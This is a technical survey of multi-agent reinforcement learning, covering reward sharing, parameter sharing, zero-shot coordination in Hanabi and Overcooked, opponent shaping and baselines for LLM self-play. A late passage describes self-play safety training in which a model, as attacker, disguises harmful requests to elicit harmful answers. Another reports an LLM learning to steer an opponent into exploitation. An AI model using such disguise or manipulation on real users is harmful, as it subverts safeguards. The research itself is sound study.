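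Setting q = p gives −1 − p + 2.5t. At p = 0 this is −1 + 2.5t, so defection is stable as long as t is below 0.4. At p = 1 it is −2 + 2.5t, so full cooperation is stable when t is above 0.8. In between, the slope is zero at p = 2.5t − 1. It is positive below that point and negative above it, so training settles there:

| Team spirit t | Probability of cooperating | Return per player |
|---|---|---|
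| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 2.69 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

At t = 0.6, a player's own return has a weight of 0.7 and the partner's 0.3. Defecting against a cooperator gains the player 2 points and loses the partner 3, for a weighted change of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5. Defecting against a defector gains the player 1 point and loses the partner 4, for a weighted change of −0.5. Each player therefore does better by choosing the opposite of its partner's action, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

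At t = 1 the slope is 1.5 − p, half the slope of the return that both players earn when they share p. In the table of returns and scores, a team spirit of t weights the diagonal entries by 1 − t + t/n and the cross terms by t/n. Raising t from 0 to 1 gradually moves the update from the own-seat gradient to 1/n of the joint gradient.

The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 are specific to these payoffs and do not carry over to Dota 2, where the heroes share the reward for winning even at t = 0. Berner and colleagues raised t to 1 during the ten months of training. In a second run with a simpler schedule, they raised t from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks, and that run matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1. Other settings also differed between the two runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of raising t from 0.8 to 1.

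Team spirit shares rewards only among teammates. Berner and colleagues subtract the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward, so the ten rewards add up to zero and a joint gradient over all ten heroes would vanish. In training, OpenAI Five uses one network to play both sides in 80% of games and plays against older versions of itself in the rest. It beat the champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that count includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

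### How good can one shared policy be?

When all seats receive the same reward, a shared policy that no small change can improve is a Nash equilibrium, as Emmons and colleagues proved for symmetric teams. The guarantee also covers teams in which only some seats are interchangeable. In a restaurant with three identical waiters and two identical cooks, for example, the waiters can share one policy and the cooks another, and the guarantee holds for the pair of policies. It also holds when there are small differences in the players' payoffs or small errors in finding the optimum.

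Even different robots in different places can count as interchangeable if the programmer must write one plan before knowing which robot will start where. Emmons and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. They expect this situation to be common among AI systems that share learned parameters.

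But an equilibrium can be a very bad outcome for the team. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number n of players who each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and it earns nothing otherwise. If every player chooses 1 with the same probability p, the chance of success is

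2 · p^(n/2) · (1 − p)^(n/2).

This is greatest at p = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Players with different policies can succeed every time, so two identical players reach half of the best possible reward, and ten reach about 0.2% of it. The coin toss is still a Nash equilibrium, as the result of Emmons and colleagues implies, because when nine of the ten players toss coins, the tenth player's choice doesn't change the expected reward.

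Kuba and colleagues attribute this shortfall to parameter sharing, but it comes from giving all players the same input. The proof by Terry and colleagues implies that a shared network could earn the full reward here if its input included seat labels. That solution is hard to find, though. Ten players who start by choosing between two actions with equal probability earn a reward in only one episode out of 512, so the network has little to learn from.

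Kuba and colleagues' other example concerns step size. Two players with separate parameters each draw a number from a bell curve, with means μ₁ = −0.25 and μ₂ = 0.25, and both receive the product of the two numbers. The expected reward is μ₁μ₂, or −0.06. Player 1 can improve it by raising μ₁ while μ₂ is positive, and player 2 by lowering μ₂ while μ₁ is negative. The update rule lets each mean move by up to 1. If only one player moves its mean by 1, the expected reward rises to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, but if both do, it falls to 0.75 × −0.75 = −0.56.

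The reward falls in the players' joint direction of change, as they conclude, but only when the steps are large. If both means move by a distance s, the expected reward is −(s − 0.25)², which rises until s = 0.25 and drops below its starting value only after s = 0.5. The own-seat gradients still point in the right direction, but they don't determine how far the players can safely move at the same time.

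Their remedy is to update the players one after another. If player 1 first moves its mean to 0.75, player 2 can then increase the expected reward by raising its own mean, and at 1.25 the expected reward is 0.94. Their algorithm, HAPPO, uses this idea, and its theoretical version never lowers the team's expected return. The argument for this requires separate parameters, because with a shared network, player 2's update would also change the policy that player 1 has just improved.

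*FP3O* (Feng, Xing and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to shared parameters. The method divides the team's advantage into one part per seat and updates the policy in two steps. In the first, every seat improves its own part as if the other seats stayed the same. In the second, every seat updates again, taking the results of the first step into account. When the seats share parameters, each step maximizes the average of their objectives. A penalty on changing the policy and a constraint on the second step keep the seats' simultaneous changes from undoing each other. Theorem 2 of the paper states that such an update does not lower the team's expected return, whether the seats share all, some or none of their parameters.

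The theorem assumes that all seats receive the same reward and choose their actions independently given the state. It also assumes exact advantages and exact maximization. The penalty's weight is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible advantage, or 39,600 times that advantage when γ = 0.99, so updates made under it would usually be tiny. The program that Feng and colleagues ran replaces the penalty with PPO's clipping, estimates the advantages from samples and checks the constraint only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

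Even the exact version guarantees only that the return won't fall. A method that never changed the policy would satisfy this guarantee, so ten players in Kuba and colleagues' game could keep choosing actions by coin toss without violating it. The theorem also doesn't cover mixed-motive games, because its proof depends on the shared reward.

### When sharing parameters helped

Feng and colleagues also ran MAPPO with three kinds of network: fully shared, partly shared (with a separate last layer for each seat) and fully separate. Their tests included StarCraft II battles and simulated robots whose joints have different controllers working as a team. The table gives median win rates for the battles and average rewards for the robots:

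| Task for MAPPO | Fully shared | Partly shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 81% | 88% | 63% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88% | 16% | 44% |
| Running robot, 6 controllers | 3,171 | 4,433 | 4,104 |
| Swimming robot, 8 controllers | 409 | 366 | 303 |

In both battles, all the units on the learning side are of the same type, so what one unit learns is useful to the others. Full sharing beat separate networks by a wide margin. The running robot's joints have different jobs, and full sharing did worst there. The swimming robot is an exception, perhaps because its body segments resemble one another. Partial sharing was not a reliable compromise. In the battle against eight zealots, it did worse than both full sharing and separate networks, and some of its training runs ended with no wins.

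All seats received the same reward in all these tests, so the differences come from how easily each network learned and which policies it could represent. How many parameters the seats share can greatly affect performance without making any seat more or less selfish.

HAPPO's results also fit the theory. In the battle of five marines against six, it won 69% of games with separate networks but only 19% with a fully shared one, where its one-at-a-time updates interfere with each other. FP3O won 91% with separate networks and 94% with a fully shared one. It was best or tied for best in 32 of the 36 combinations of task and network type. This supports its design, even though the theorem does not cover the approximations.

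## Experiments in team games and social dilemmas

MAPPO's score in two-player Hanabi comes from games in which the same policy plays both seats, as it did in training. The score could be far lower if a person or a separately trained program took the second seat. In a social dilemma, an unfamiliar partner may also defect, and a policy trained only with copies of itself may never have learned to handle that.

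### Hanabi with an unfamiliar partner

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduce the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1, but another training run will probably settle on a different one, since nothing distinguishes the nine. Players from separate runs therefore match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if they all chose the tenth lever, but self-play favors the other nine because their reward is higher when both players come from the same run.

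Their method, other-play, makes arbitrary choices useless during training. The programmer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are the rearrangements of the nine equal levers. The policy π then plays with a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabelling φ. Self-play maximizes J(π, π), while other-play maximizes

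E[ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where the average runs over the relabellings. A policy that pulls one of the nine equal levers now has a partner that pulls any of the nine at random, so it earns only 0.11 in training too. Pulling the tenth lever earns 0.9, because no relabelling moves it.

In Hanabi, the players lay out cards in numerical order within each of five colours, and a player can use up a hint to show which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Any hint can also carry a private meaning. The rules treat all colours alike, so other-play shuffles the colours separately for each player in every training game.

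Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD (simplified action decoder), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard. For each combination, they trained 12 policies with four network designs and three random seeds. Every pairing of policies from the same combination then played 10,000 games:

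| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with separately trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column differ by less than 0.2 points, while those in the second differ by almost 20. So a policy's score with its own copy is a very poor predictor of how well it cooperates with others. In one mismatched pair of SAD policies, the first used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second treated it as "play your second card".

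Other-play helped with and without the auxiliary task, but the auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues explain that the auxiliary task encourages policies to act on the information they actually have about the cards. Other-play can't remove a convention that treats all colours the same. One policy trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and this policy was the worst partner for the best policy in its group.

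*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar gap in three-player Hanabi, where other-play scored 23.98 with its own copies and 17.36 with separately trained partners. The first level of the paper's method, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 with its own copies, about 3.5 points lower than other-play, and 20.41 with separately trained partners, about 3 points higher.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with a program trained with other-play and the auxiliary task, and 9.15 with a self-play program from earlier work. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so a program that scores well with separately trained programs may not score well with people. The two programs came from different projects, so other-play may not account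 for the whole difference.

### Conventions without shared parameters

Private conventions come from co-adaptation, in which each player learns to fit what its partner currently does. A shared network makes this easy but isn't necessary. Take the taxi game in which both taxis earn 1 if they drive to the same place, and let each taxi have its own network. If they drive to work with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

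pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Its slope is 2q − 1 for the first taxi and 2p − 1 for the second. A pair that starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.55 has positive slopes and ends up always driving to work, while a pair that starts at 0.4 and 0.45 ends up always driving to the residential area. Each pair earns 1, but a taxi from one pair earns nothing when matched with a taxi from the other.

Each taxi followed only its own-seat gradient, so a private convention is no sign that the training used cross terms or shared parameters.

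*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found the same weakness in a cooking game based on the video game Overcooked. It compared three methods: self-play, training a population of agents, and planning both players' actions together. All three produced agents that did very well with each other but much worse with a network that imitated human players.

### Frozen partners in Overcooked

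A frozen partner can't adapt to the learner, so the two can't develop a new convention together. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used this idea in a version of Overcooked where two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. In some kitchens, they also have to agree on a walking direction to avoid blocking each other.

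Fictitious co-play has two stages. The first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves three snapshots of each: one before training, one when the agent reaches half of its final reward, and one at the end. The second trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 snapshots. The partners differ in their conventions because they come from separate training runs, and in skill because they were saved at different points in training.

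In the taxi example with a single old snapshot, the learner adapted to that snapshot and then did badly with a copy of itself. With 96 partners, no single adaptation works for all of them, but the learner has a memory, so it can adjust to its partner's actions during the game.

Strouse and colleagues tested how much the unfinished partners mattered by training another agent only with the 32 final snapshots. The table shows the average number of soups that a pair delivered per game:

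| Test partner | Trained with all snapshots | Trained with final snapshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents not used in training | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row is unsurprising, because a third of the snapshots in the full pool were untrained too. The first row is better evidence, since neither agent had seen any human play. Adding self-play agents to the pool raised deliveries with the imitation network from 8.4 with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

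The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with partners trained by different methods. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent trained alongside an imitation of human play, or an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together. Those 32 agents had separate networks and many partners, but all were still learning and could settle on the same habits. One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know when to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

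The first-stage agents all learn to maximize the game's reward, so the pool contains no partners that pursue a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is more efficient to make than tomato soup. All the partners in the pool cook onion soup, and an agent trained with them disrupts the plans of a person who prefers to make tomato soup.

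### Cooperation without a defence

The repeated prisoner's dilemma adds an incentive to defect. Aghajohari and colleagues use a six-round version. In each round, two cooperators receive −1 each and two defectors receive −2 each. If only one player defects, that player receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3. The policy takes both players' actions from the previous round as input.

Foerster and colleagues (2018) and Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that two independent learners that each maximize their own return end up always defecting. Each earns −12 over the six rounds, but would have earned −6 if both had always cooperated. Learners that maximize the sum of both returns always cooperate.

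With these payoffs, a player who defects gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, whatever the partner does. Every defection therefore lowers the sum by 1, even one that punishes an earlier defection. Retaliation could raise the sum only by deterring later defections, but a partner that also maximizes the sum has no reason to defect.

Once both copies always cooperate, the update no longer includes the score of any action taken after a partner's defection, so training can't correct a bad response to defection. Against a partner that always defects, a policy that always cooperates earns −18, while tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, earns −13.

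Opponent shaping gives a learner a selfish reason to retaliate. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step Δθ₁ to improve its own return. The learner maximizes J₀(θ₀, θ₁ + Δθ₁), its own return after that step. The step depends on how the learner plays, so punishing defection can raise the learner's return by making the opponent learn to cooperate. The joint gradient, by contrast, changes both players' policies to raise the sum of their returns. LOLA learns tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. POLA (proximal LOLA), by Zhao and colleagues, limits how much each step changes the action probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how the parameters represent the policy. Both methods look only a few learning steps ahead, and Aghajohari and colleagues found that an opponent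 that keeps training against a fixed POLA policy can exploit it.

### Adding a joint term to best-response training

Aghajohari and colleagues tested what the self-play step adds to best response shaping. In the six-round game, the agent's opponent finds its most profitable reply by trying every sequence of its own actions. The self-play step follows the joint gradient because the game is symmetric.

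The experiment compared ten agents trained with this step to ten trained without it. The agents trained with it learned tit-for-tat. The others defected in the first round and then copied the opponent's last move, a strategy the paper calls cynic tit-for-tat.

The payoffs explain why the self-play step makes this difference. The best reply to either strategy is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, when it is too late for punishment. The agent's total returns are then:

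| Agent's strategy | Against the best reply | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy | −8 | −6 |
| Defect first, then copy | −7 | −12 |

Defecting first gains the agent a point against the opponent that plays the best reply, but loses it 6 points against a copy of itself, because both players see a defection in the first round and keep defecting. Without the self-play step, the agent never plays a copy of itself, so this loss doesn't affect its training.

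All the agents also trained against the opponent with the best reply, so the experiment shows what a joint term adds to training that already rewards retaliation, but not what the term would do alone.

Aghajohari and colleagues also tested the method in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a three-by-three grid. Any coin is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. These are the same gains and losses as for defecting in the six-round game. There are too many possible games to search them all, so a second neural network learns to approximate the best reply. It estimates the agent's likely reactions by simulating short continuations of the game. The average returns were:

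| Agent | With its own copy | With an agent that takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Best response shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperate | 0.34 | −0.31 |

Agents trained with best response shaping cooperated almost perfectly with their own copies and lost much less to a constant defector than unconditional cooperators did. POLA agents lost even less to the constant defector but cooperated less with their copies. The POLA average of 0.23 covers six training runs. Two produced agents that exploited others and couldn't cooperate with their own copies, and the other four produced more cooperative agents, which other POLA agents exploited.

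A search program that approximated the best reply always cooperated with agents trained by best response shaping, but against POLA agents it earned more by sometimes defecting. When the two kinds of agents played each other, the best response shaping agents answered 84% of defections by defecting, compared with 31% for the POLA agents. The POLA figure is based on only 72 cases, because the best response shaping agents rarely defected first.

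Without the self-play step, agents in the Coin Game exploited opponents that always cooperated and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. This agrees with the result in the six-round game but is weaker evidence, because each version had only three training runs and the versions also differed in their learning rates and in how many past agents they stored.

### When individual and collective gradients conflict

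Maximizing the total can also leave some of the cooperating players with little reward. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained four agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless someone clears away waste. Picking an apple earns 1 point and cleaning earns nothing. When all four agents learned from their average return, one took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. The average return depends only on how many apples the group picks, not on who picks them.

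The FCGrad method computes two gradients for each agent's parameters. The individual gradient g_ind improves the agent's own return, and the collective gradient g_col improves the average return of all the agents. In the table of returns and scores, g_ind is the diagonal entry in the agent's own column, and g_col is the average of that whole column.

If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the agent follows

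(1 − β) g_ind + β g_col,

which is the same mixture as team spirit, with β in place of t. If the inner product is negative, small steps along either gradient would lower the other objective. An agent that earns no more than the average then follows

g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / |g_col|²) g_col.

This removes the part of its individual gradient that works against the group. An agent that earns more than the average instead follows g_col without the part that would lower its own return.

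Suppose g_ind is (1, 2) and g_col is (1, −1), so their inner product is −1. An agent that earns less than average follows (1.5, 1.5). A small step in this direction improves its own return and, to first order, leaves the average unchanged. An agent that earns more than average follows (1.2, −0.6), which improves the average and, to first order, leaves its own return unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind doesn't lower the updating agent's return or the group's average. The proof covers one agent's update at a time, and another agent's update can still lower the first agent's return. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to all agents learning at once, although Kim and Sycara say it does.

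The method can also get stuck. One example is the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where each player's only parameter is its probability of cooperating. A player's own return always falls as it cooperates more, while the average return always rises. The gradients of these two returns point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the conflicting part leaves nothing and neither player changes. If one starts by cooperating 90% of the time and the other 10%, they keep earning 0.41 and 4.41 respectively. A second theorem in the paper states that such gaps shrink to zero if conflicts keep recurring. Conflicts recur at every step here, so the theorem seems to need a further condition that the remaining gradient isn't zero.

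Networks with many parameters usually have directions that avoid the conflict, and in Kim and Sycara's experiments the method worked well. They used three games: Cleanup, a Coin Game in which 15 of every 16 coins are green, and Harvest, in which apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them nearby. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, which is 0 when all earn the same and rises with inequality:

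| What each agent followed | Unequal Coin Game | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual gradient | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Collective gradient | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Fixed mixture of both | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, agents trained with FCGrad achieved about the same total return as agents trained on the collective gradient, and the worst-off agent's return was higher. Agents that followed only their individual gradients failed to learn the game because no agent had an individual incentive to clean.

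The fixed mixture uses the same β but ignores conflicts. It accounts for most of the gain in equality in the Coin Game and Cleanup, so the conflict rule contributes less in those games than a comparison with purely individual or collective training suggests. In Harvest, the fixed mixture led to slightly less equal outcomes than individual training, and the conflict rule made a clearer difference. The results are averages over four training runs.

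### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models can learn to defect even though their pretraining data includes a great deal about cooperation, which might make them less inclined to defect than networks trained from scratch. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Each copy had its own trainable parameters and learned from its own payoffs with PPO. In five training runs, both copies learned to defect and earned an average of 1 point per round.

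*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reaches the same result with several open models, using a version of GRPO that credits each player with its own return. The prompts label the two actions A and B and don't mention the prisoner's dilemma, which makes it harder for a model to rely on text about the game in its training data.

The paper also includes two games about dividing goods. In one, players state how many hats, books and balls they want, and if they together ask for more than there are, each receives a share in proportion to its request. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books, and one player values each hat at 10 and each book at 1, while the other has the opposite values. If both ask for everything, each receives five of each item and earns 55, but if each asks only for the items it values highly, both earn 100. Models trained on their own returns again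 learned to make greedy requests, both in this game and in the second, where players send each other a message before they divide a pile of coins.

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, the paper adapts an existing method called Advantage Alignment. Let Aₜ be the player's own advantage from its action at step t and Bₜ the partner's. Own-seat training multiplies the score of the action by Aₜ. Advantage Alignment multiplies it by

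Aₜ + βγ Bₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ,

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the second term.

The second term is a cross term whose sign depends on how the game has gone for the player so far. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and an action loses the player 1 point and gains the partner 3. If the player's earlier advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = +5, so the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, so it becomes less likely. The player therefore learns to help its partner only when the game has gone well for the player. The joint gradient would make the action more likely in both cases, because the action raises the players' combined score by 2.

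LOLA would be impractical for a language model because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment needs only the advantages of both players, which are available in training. The finished model plays without access to its partner's rewards. The training opponent is sometimes the current model and sometimes a stored earlier version.

In all three games, models trained this way earned more together than models trained only on their own returns. They also resisted exploitation when they were kept fixed and another model learned to play against them for its own gain. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, cooperated too readily when set to think only briefly, and greedy models exploited it.

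Garcia Segura and colleagues show that a model can also use opponent shaping selfishly. Their shaping model updates its parameters only after its opponent has learned from five successive episodes, so it can learn how its play affects what the opponent learns. Its objective is still its own total payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it steered the opponent into an exploitable position. In a stag hunt, where both players earn the most by hunting together, the same method led them to cooperate.

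## Language models that play opposing roles

When one language model plays both sides of a game, its prompt specifies which side it is on, and the same parameters generate both sides' moves. All the systems in this section that train on game results reward each side's text according to that side's result. They differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the reward, and some papers claim more for that choice than the mathematics supports.

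### SPIRAL and its two baselines

*SPIRAL* trains a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and a negotiation game in which two players trade wood and gold that they value differently. At each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move, and the program passes the move to the game. The whole response counts as one action, so its score is the sum of the scores of its tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds text. The update follows

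E[ (R₀ − b₀) S₀ + (R₁ − b₁) S₁ ],

which is the own-seat gradient with a separate baseline for each role. Each game has its own pair of baselines, because moving first may be a large advantage in one game and a small one in another.

The baseline is a running average of the role's returns. After each game, the program replaces b with 0.95b + 0.05R and only then subtracts it from R. As with a group mean that includes the sample itself, this only shortens the update, here by 5%:

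R − (0.95b + 0.05R) = 0.95(R − b).

After 400 training steps on the three games, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge, up from 34.0%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised its average to 39.7%. The size of the gain may depend heavily on the games. *Breaking the Impasse* applied SPIRAL's method to the same model with games of free conversation, and the model's average on the same eight tests rose only from 31.1% to 34.7%.

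As in the quiz game, the model's results against itself show little of this progress. In Kuhn poker, it won 52.3% of games at step 16 and 50.9% at step 384, both against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but ended about 5 percentage points behind the self-play model in mathematics and 3 points behind in general reasoning. *SPIRAL* attributes this to overfitting, with the model learning to exploit one opponent's habits.

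### What happened without the baseline

*SPIRAL* also includes training runs in which the update used raw returns, without subtracting baselines. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. Its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%, while that of the model trained with baselines rose from 40% to 47%. Without baselines, the gradient norm fluctuated wildly and dropped almost to zero after step 200. It stayed near 0.1 with baselines.

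The paper concludes that the loss of written reasoning caused the fall in mathematics performance, because the two happened together. But elsewhere it dates the loss of reasoning to after step 200, later than the fall in performance, so the order of events doesn't clearly support this explanation.

In a zero-sum game, the average return over both roles is always zero, so subtracting it as a shared baseline is the same as using no baseline. To the extent that the rewards are exactly opposed, the experiment that removed the baseline therefore also compares separate baselines with a shared one, and separate baselines did much better.

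### Noise or bias?

The claim in *Breaking the Impasse* that one baseline for both roles biases the gradient would explain such results, but a constant baseline only adds noise. A small example shows how much. Suppose the first player has a large advantage and wins 90% of games after a good opening move and 70% after a bad one. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the expected returns are 0.8 and 0.4. The player chooses each move half the time, and the scores are +½ for the good move and −½ for the bad one. With a constant baseline b, the average update is

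½ × ½ × (0.8 − b) − ½ × ½ × (0.4 − b) = 0.1.

The estimate averages 0.1 with either the shared baseline (b = 0, the average over both roles) or the separate one (b = 0.6, the first player's own average), because the baseline cancels. Its variance is 0.24 with the shared baseline and 0.15 with the separate one, so the program needs 1.6 times as many games with the shared baseline to get an equally precise estimate.

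The shared baseline requires more extra games as the result becomes more predictable. If the first player wins 99% of games after the good move and 97% after the bad one, the shared baseline requires about 13 times as many games. Noise this large could ruin a training run, so the collapse in SPIRAL's experiment is not evidence of bias.

A constant baseline can cause bias if the update is more complicated. One common complication is to divide each response's score by its length L, so that long responses don't dominate. Subtracting b then changes the average update by

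−b E[S/L] = −b ∇E[1/L],

which is generally not zero, because the model's choice of words also determines the length. Suppose a role expects a return of 0.6 but the shared baseline is 0. The excess of 0.6 adds 0.6 ∇E[1/L] to the update, which favours short responses whether or not they help to win. The other role expects −0.6, so its update favours long ones. SPIRAL does not divide by length, and neither does the formula in *Breaking the Impasse*.

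Clipping can also introduce bias. If the program makes several passes through a batch, clipping removes some of the gradient terms that would otherwise cancel. *Breaking the Impasse* makes one pass over each batch of 128 samples, so the action probabilities have not changed when it computes the update, and clipping has no effect. Its claim about bias is wrong in that setting.

### A baseline that does change the goal

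*Breaking the Impasse* proposes DEPT, a method with a deliberately biased baseline, to address a weakness of using separate baselines for each role. If every game ends the same way, for example because both players refuse every trade and draw, each role's baseline approaches its return, and the advantages approach zero. The model then stops learning, even if both players are bad at the game.

DEPT detects this situation when the results have become nearly uniform and a fast and a slow running average of the returns agree. It then gradually replaces the ordinary baseline with one that depends on how the game ended. For the most common result, it subtracts the highest value the fast average has reached, and for any other result, it subtracts the lowest.

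Suppose these values are 0.6 and −0.6, nearly every game is a draw, and the replacement is complete. The advantages are then:

| Result | Return | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Draw | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Loss | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The update now favours a loss over a draw. A constant baseline could not cause this, because subtracting the same number from all three returns leaves their order unchanged.

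This bias may be useful, since it makes the model try something other than drawing. In a negotiation game with five goods, Qwen3-4B-Base won an average of 32.4% of games against three commercial models when trained with DEPT, compared with 16.8% when trained with SPIRAL's method. The comparison used the best checkpoint from the SPIRAL run and the final one from the DEPT run, so the choice of checkpoints did not favour DEPT.

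### When both players share a group

GRPO uses the mean return of a group of samples as its baseline, rather than a running average, so the choice of group matters. The simplest way to apply it to two-player games is to put both players' returns in one group. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with this approach in *MARSHAL*, then replace it with a separate group for each role.

What does the pooled version optimize? Let the group contain G independent games, and leave out GRPO's division by the spread of the returns for now. The baseline is the mean of 2G returns:

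b = (1/2G) Σ (R₀ + R₁).

Consider seat 0's actions in one of these games. The returns from the other games are independent of these actions, and the average score is zero, so the other games drop out of the average. The returns from the same game remain:

E[ (R₀ − b) S₀ ] = (1 − 1/2G) E[ R₀ S₀ ] − (1/2G) E[ R₁ S₀ ].

Seat 0 therefore changes its own play to increase

(1 − 1/2G) J₀ − (1/2G) J₁,

and seat 1 does the same with the two returns exchanged. The pooled baseline has introduced cross terms with a minus sign. The joint gradient credits a seat for its opponent's gains, while this update penalizes the seat for them.

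In a zero-sum game, J₁ is −J₀, so the two parts add up to J₀. The pooled baseline is zero in every batch, so it doesn't change the update.

In a mixed-motive game, the pooled baseline rewards each player for lowering the opponent's return. With four games in the group, a player's own return has a weight of 7/8 and the opponent's −1/8. An action that gains the player 1 point and the opponent 10 points has a weighted value of 7/8 − 10/8 = −3/8, so training makes it less likely even though it benefits both players. With only one game in the group, each player trains on half the difference between the two returns, which turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one.

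In a team game, J₀ and J₁ are equal, and each seat follows (1 − 1/G) J₀, where G is the number of games. This factor only shortens the update by a quarter when G = 4, but a single game leaves no signal because each player's return equals the mean of the two returns.

Using a separate group for each role removes the rivalry between the roles. Seat 0's update then follows the gradient of (1 − 1/G) J₀ in every type of game, where G is the number of games in each group, so the update keeps its direction as long as each group contains at least two games. With one game per role, the factor 1 − 1/G is zero and the signal disappears, in zero-sum games as well.

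These effects shrink as the group grows. With 64 games, the opponent's return has a weight of only −1/128. Yuan and colleagues group all the episodes from a game together, so pooling would probably harm their training more by adding noise than by creating rivalry between the roles. Their update also divides by the length of each response, so a poor baseline could push one role towards short responses and the other towards long ones.

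Dividing by the standard deviation of the pooled returns, as standard GRPO does, scales both seats' updates by the same factor in each batch, so the means still cancel in a zero-sum game. In other games, the weights above are only approximate, because the standard deviation also depends on the returns.

### Players, attackers and judges

Yuan and colleagues use their update for both competition and cooperation, training a model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. In Mini Hanabi, both players receive 1 point for each card either of them plays successfully, so crediting each player with its own return also trains them to help each other. The program credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards, since a move cannot affect earlier rewards.

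The opposing roles can also come from outside conventional games. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for safety by having it play both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a request it is given, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then checks whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker gains and the defender loses if the answer is harmful, or if the defender refuses a harmless request.

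*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three roles. A Proposer writes questions, a Solver answers them and a Judge grades both the questions and the answers. The Proposer gets a higher reward when the Solver does badly, but its reward also depends on the grade for the question's quality, which discourages impossible questions.

The systems compare as follows:

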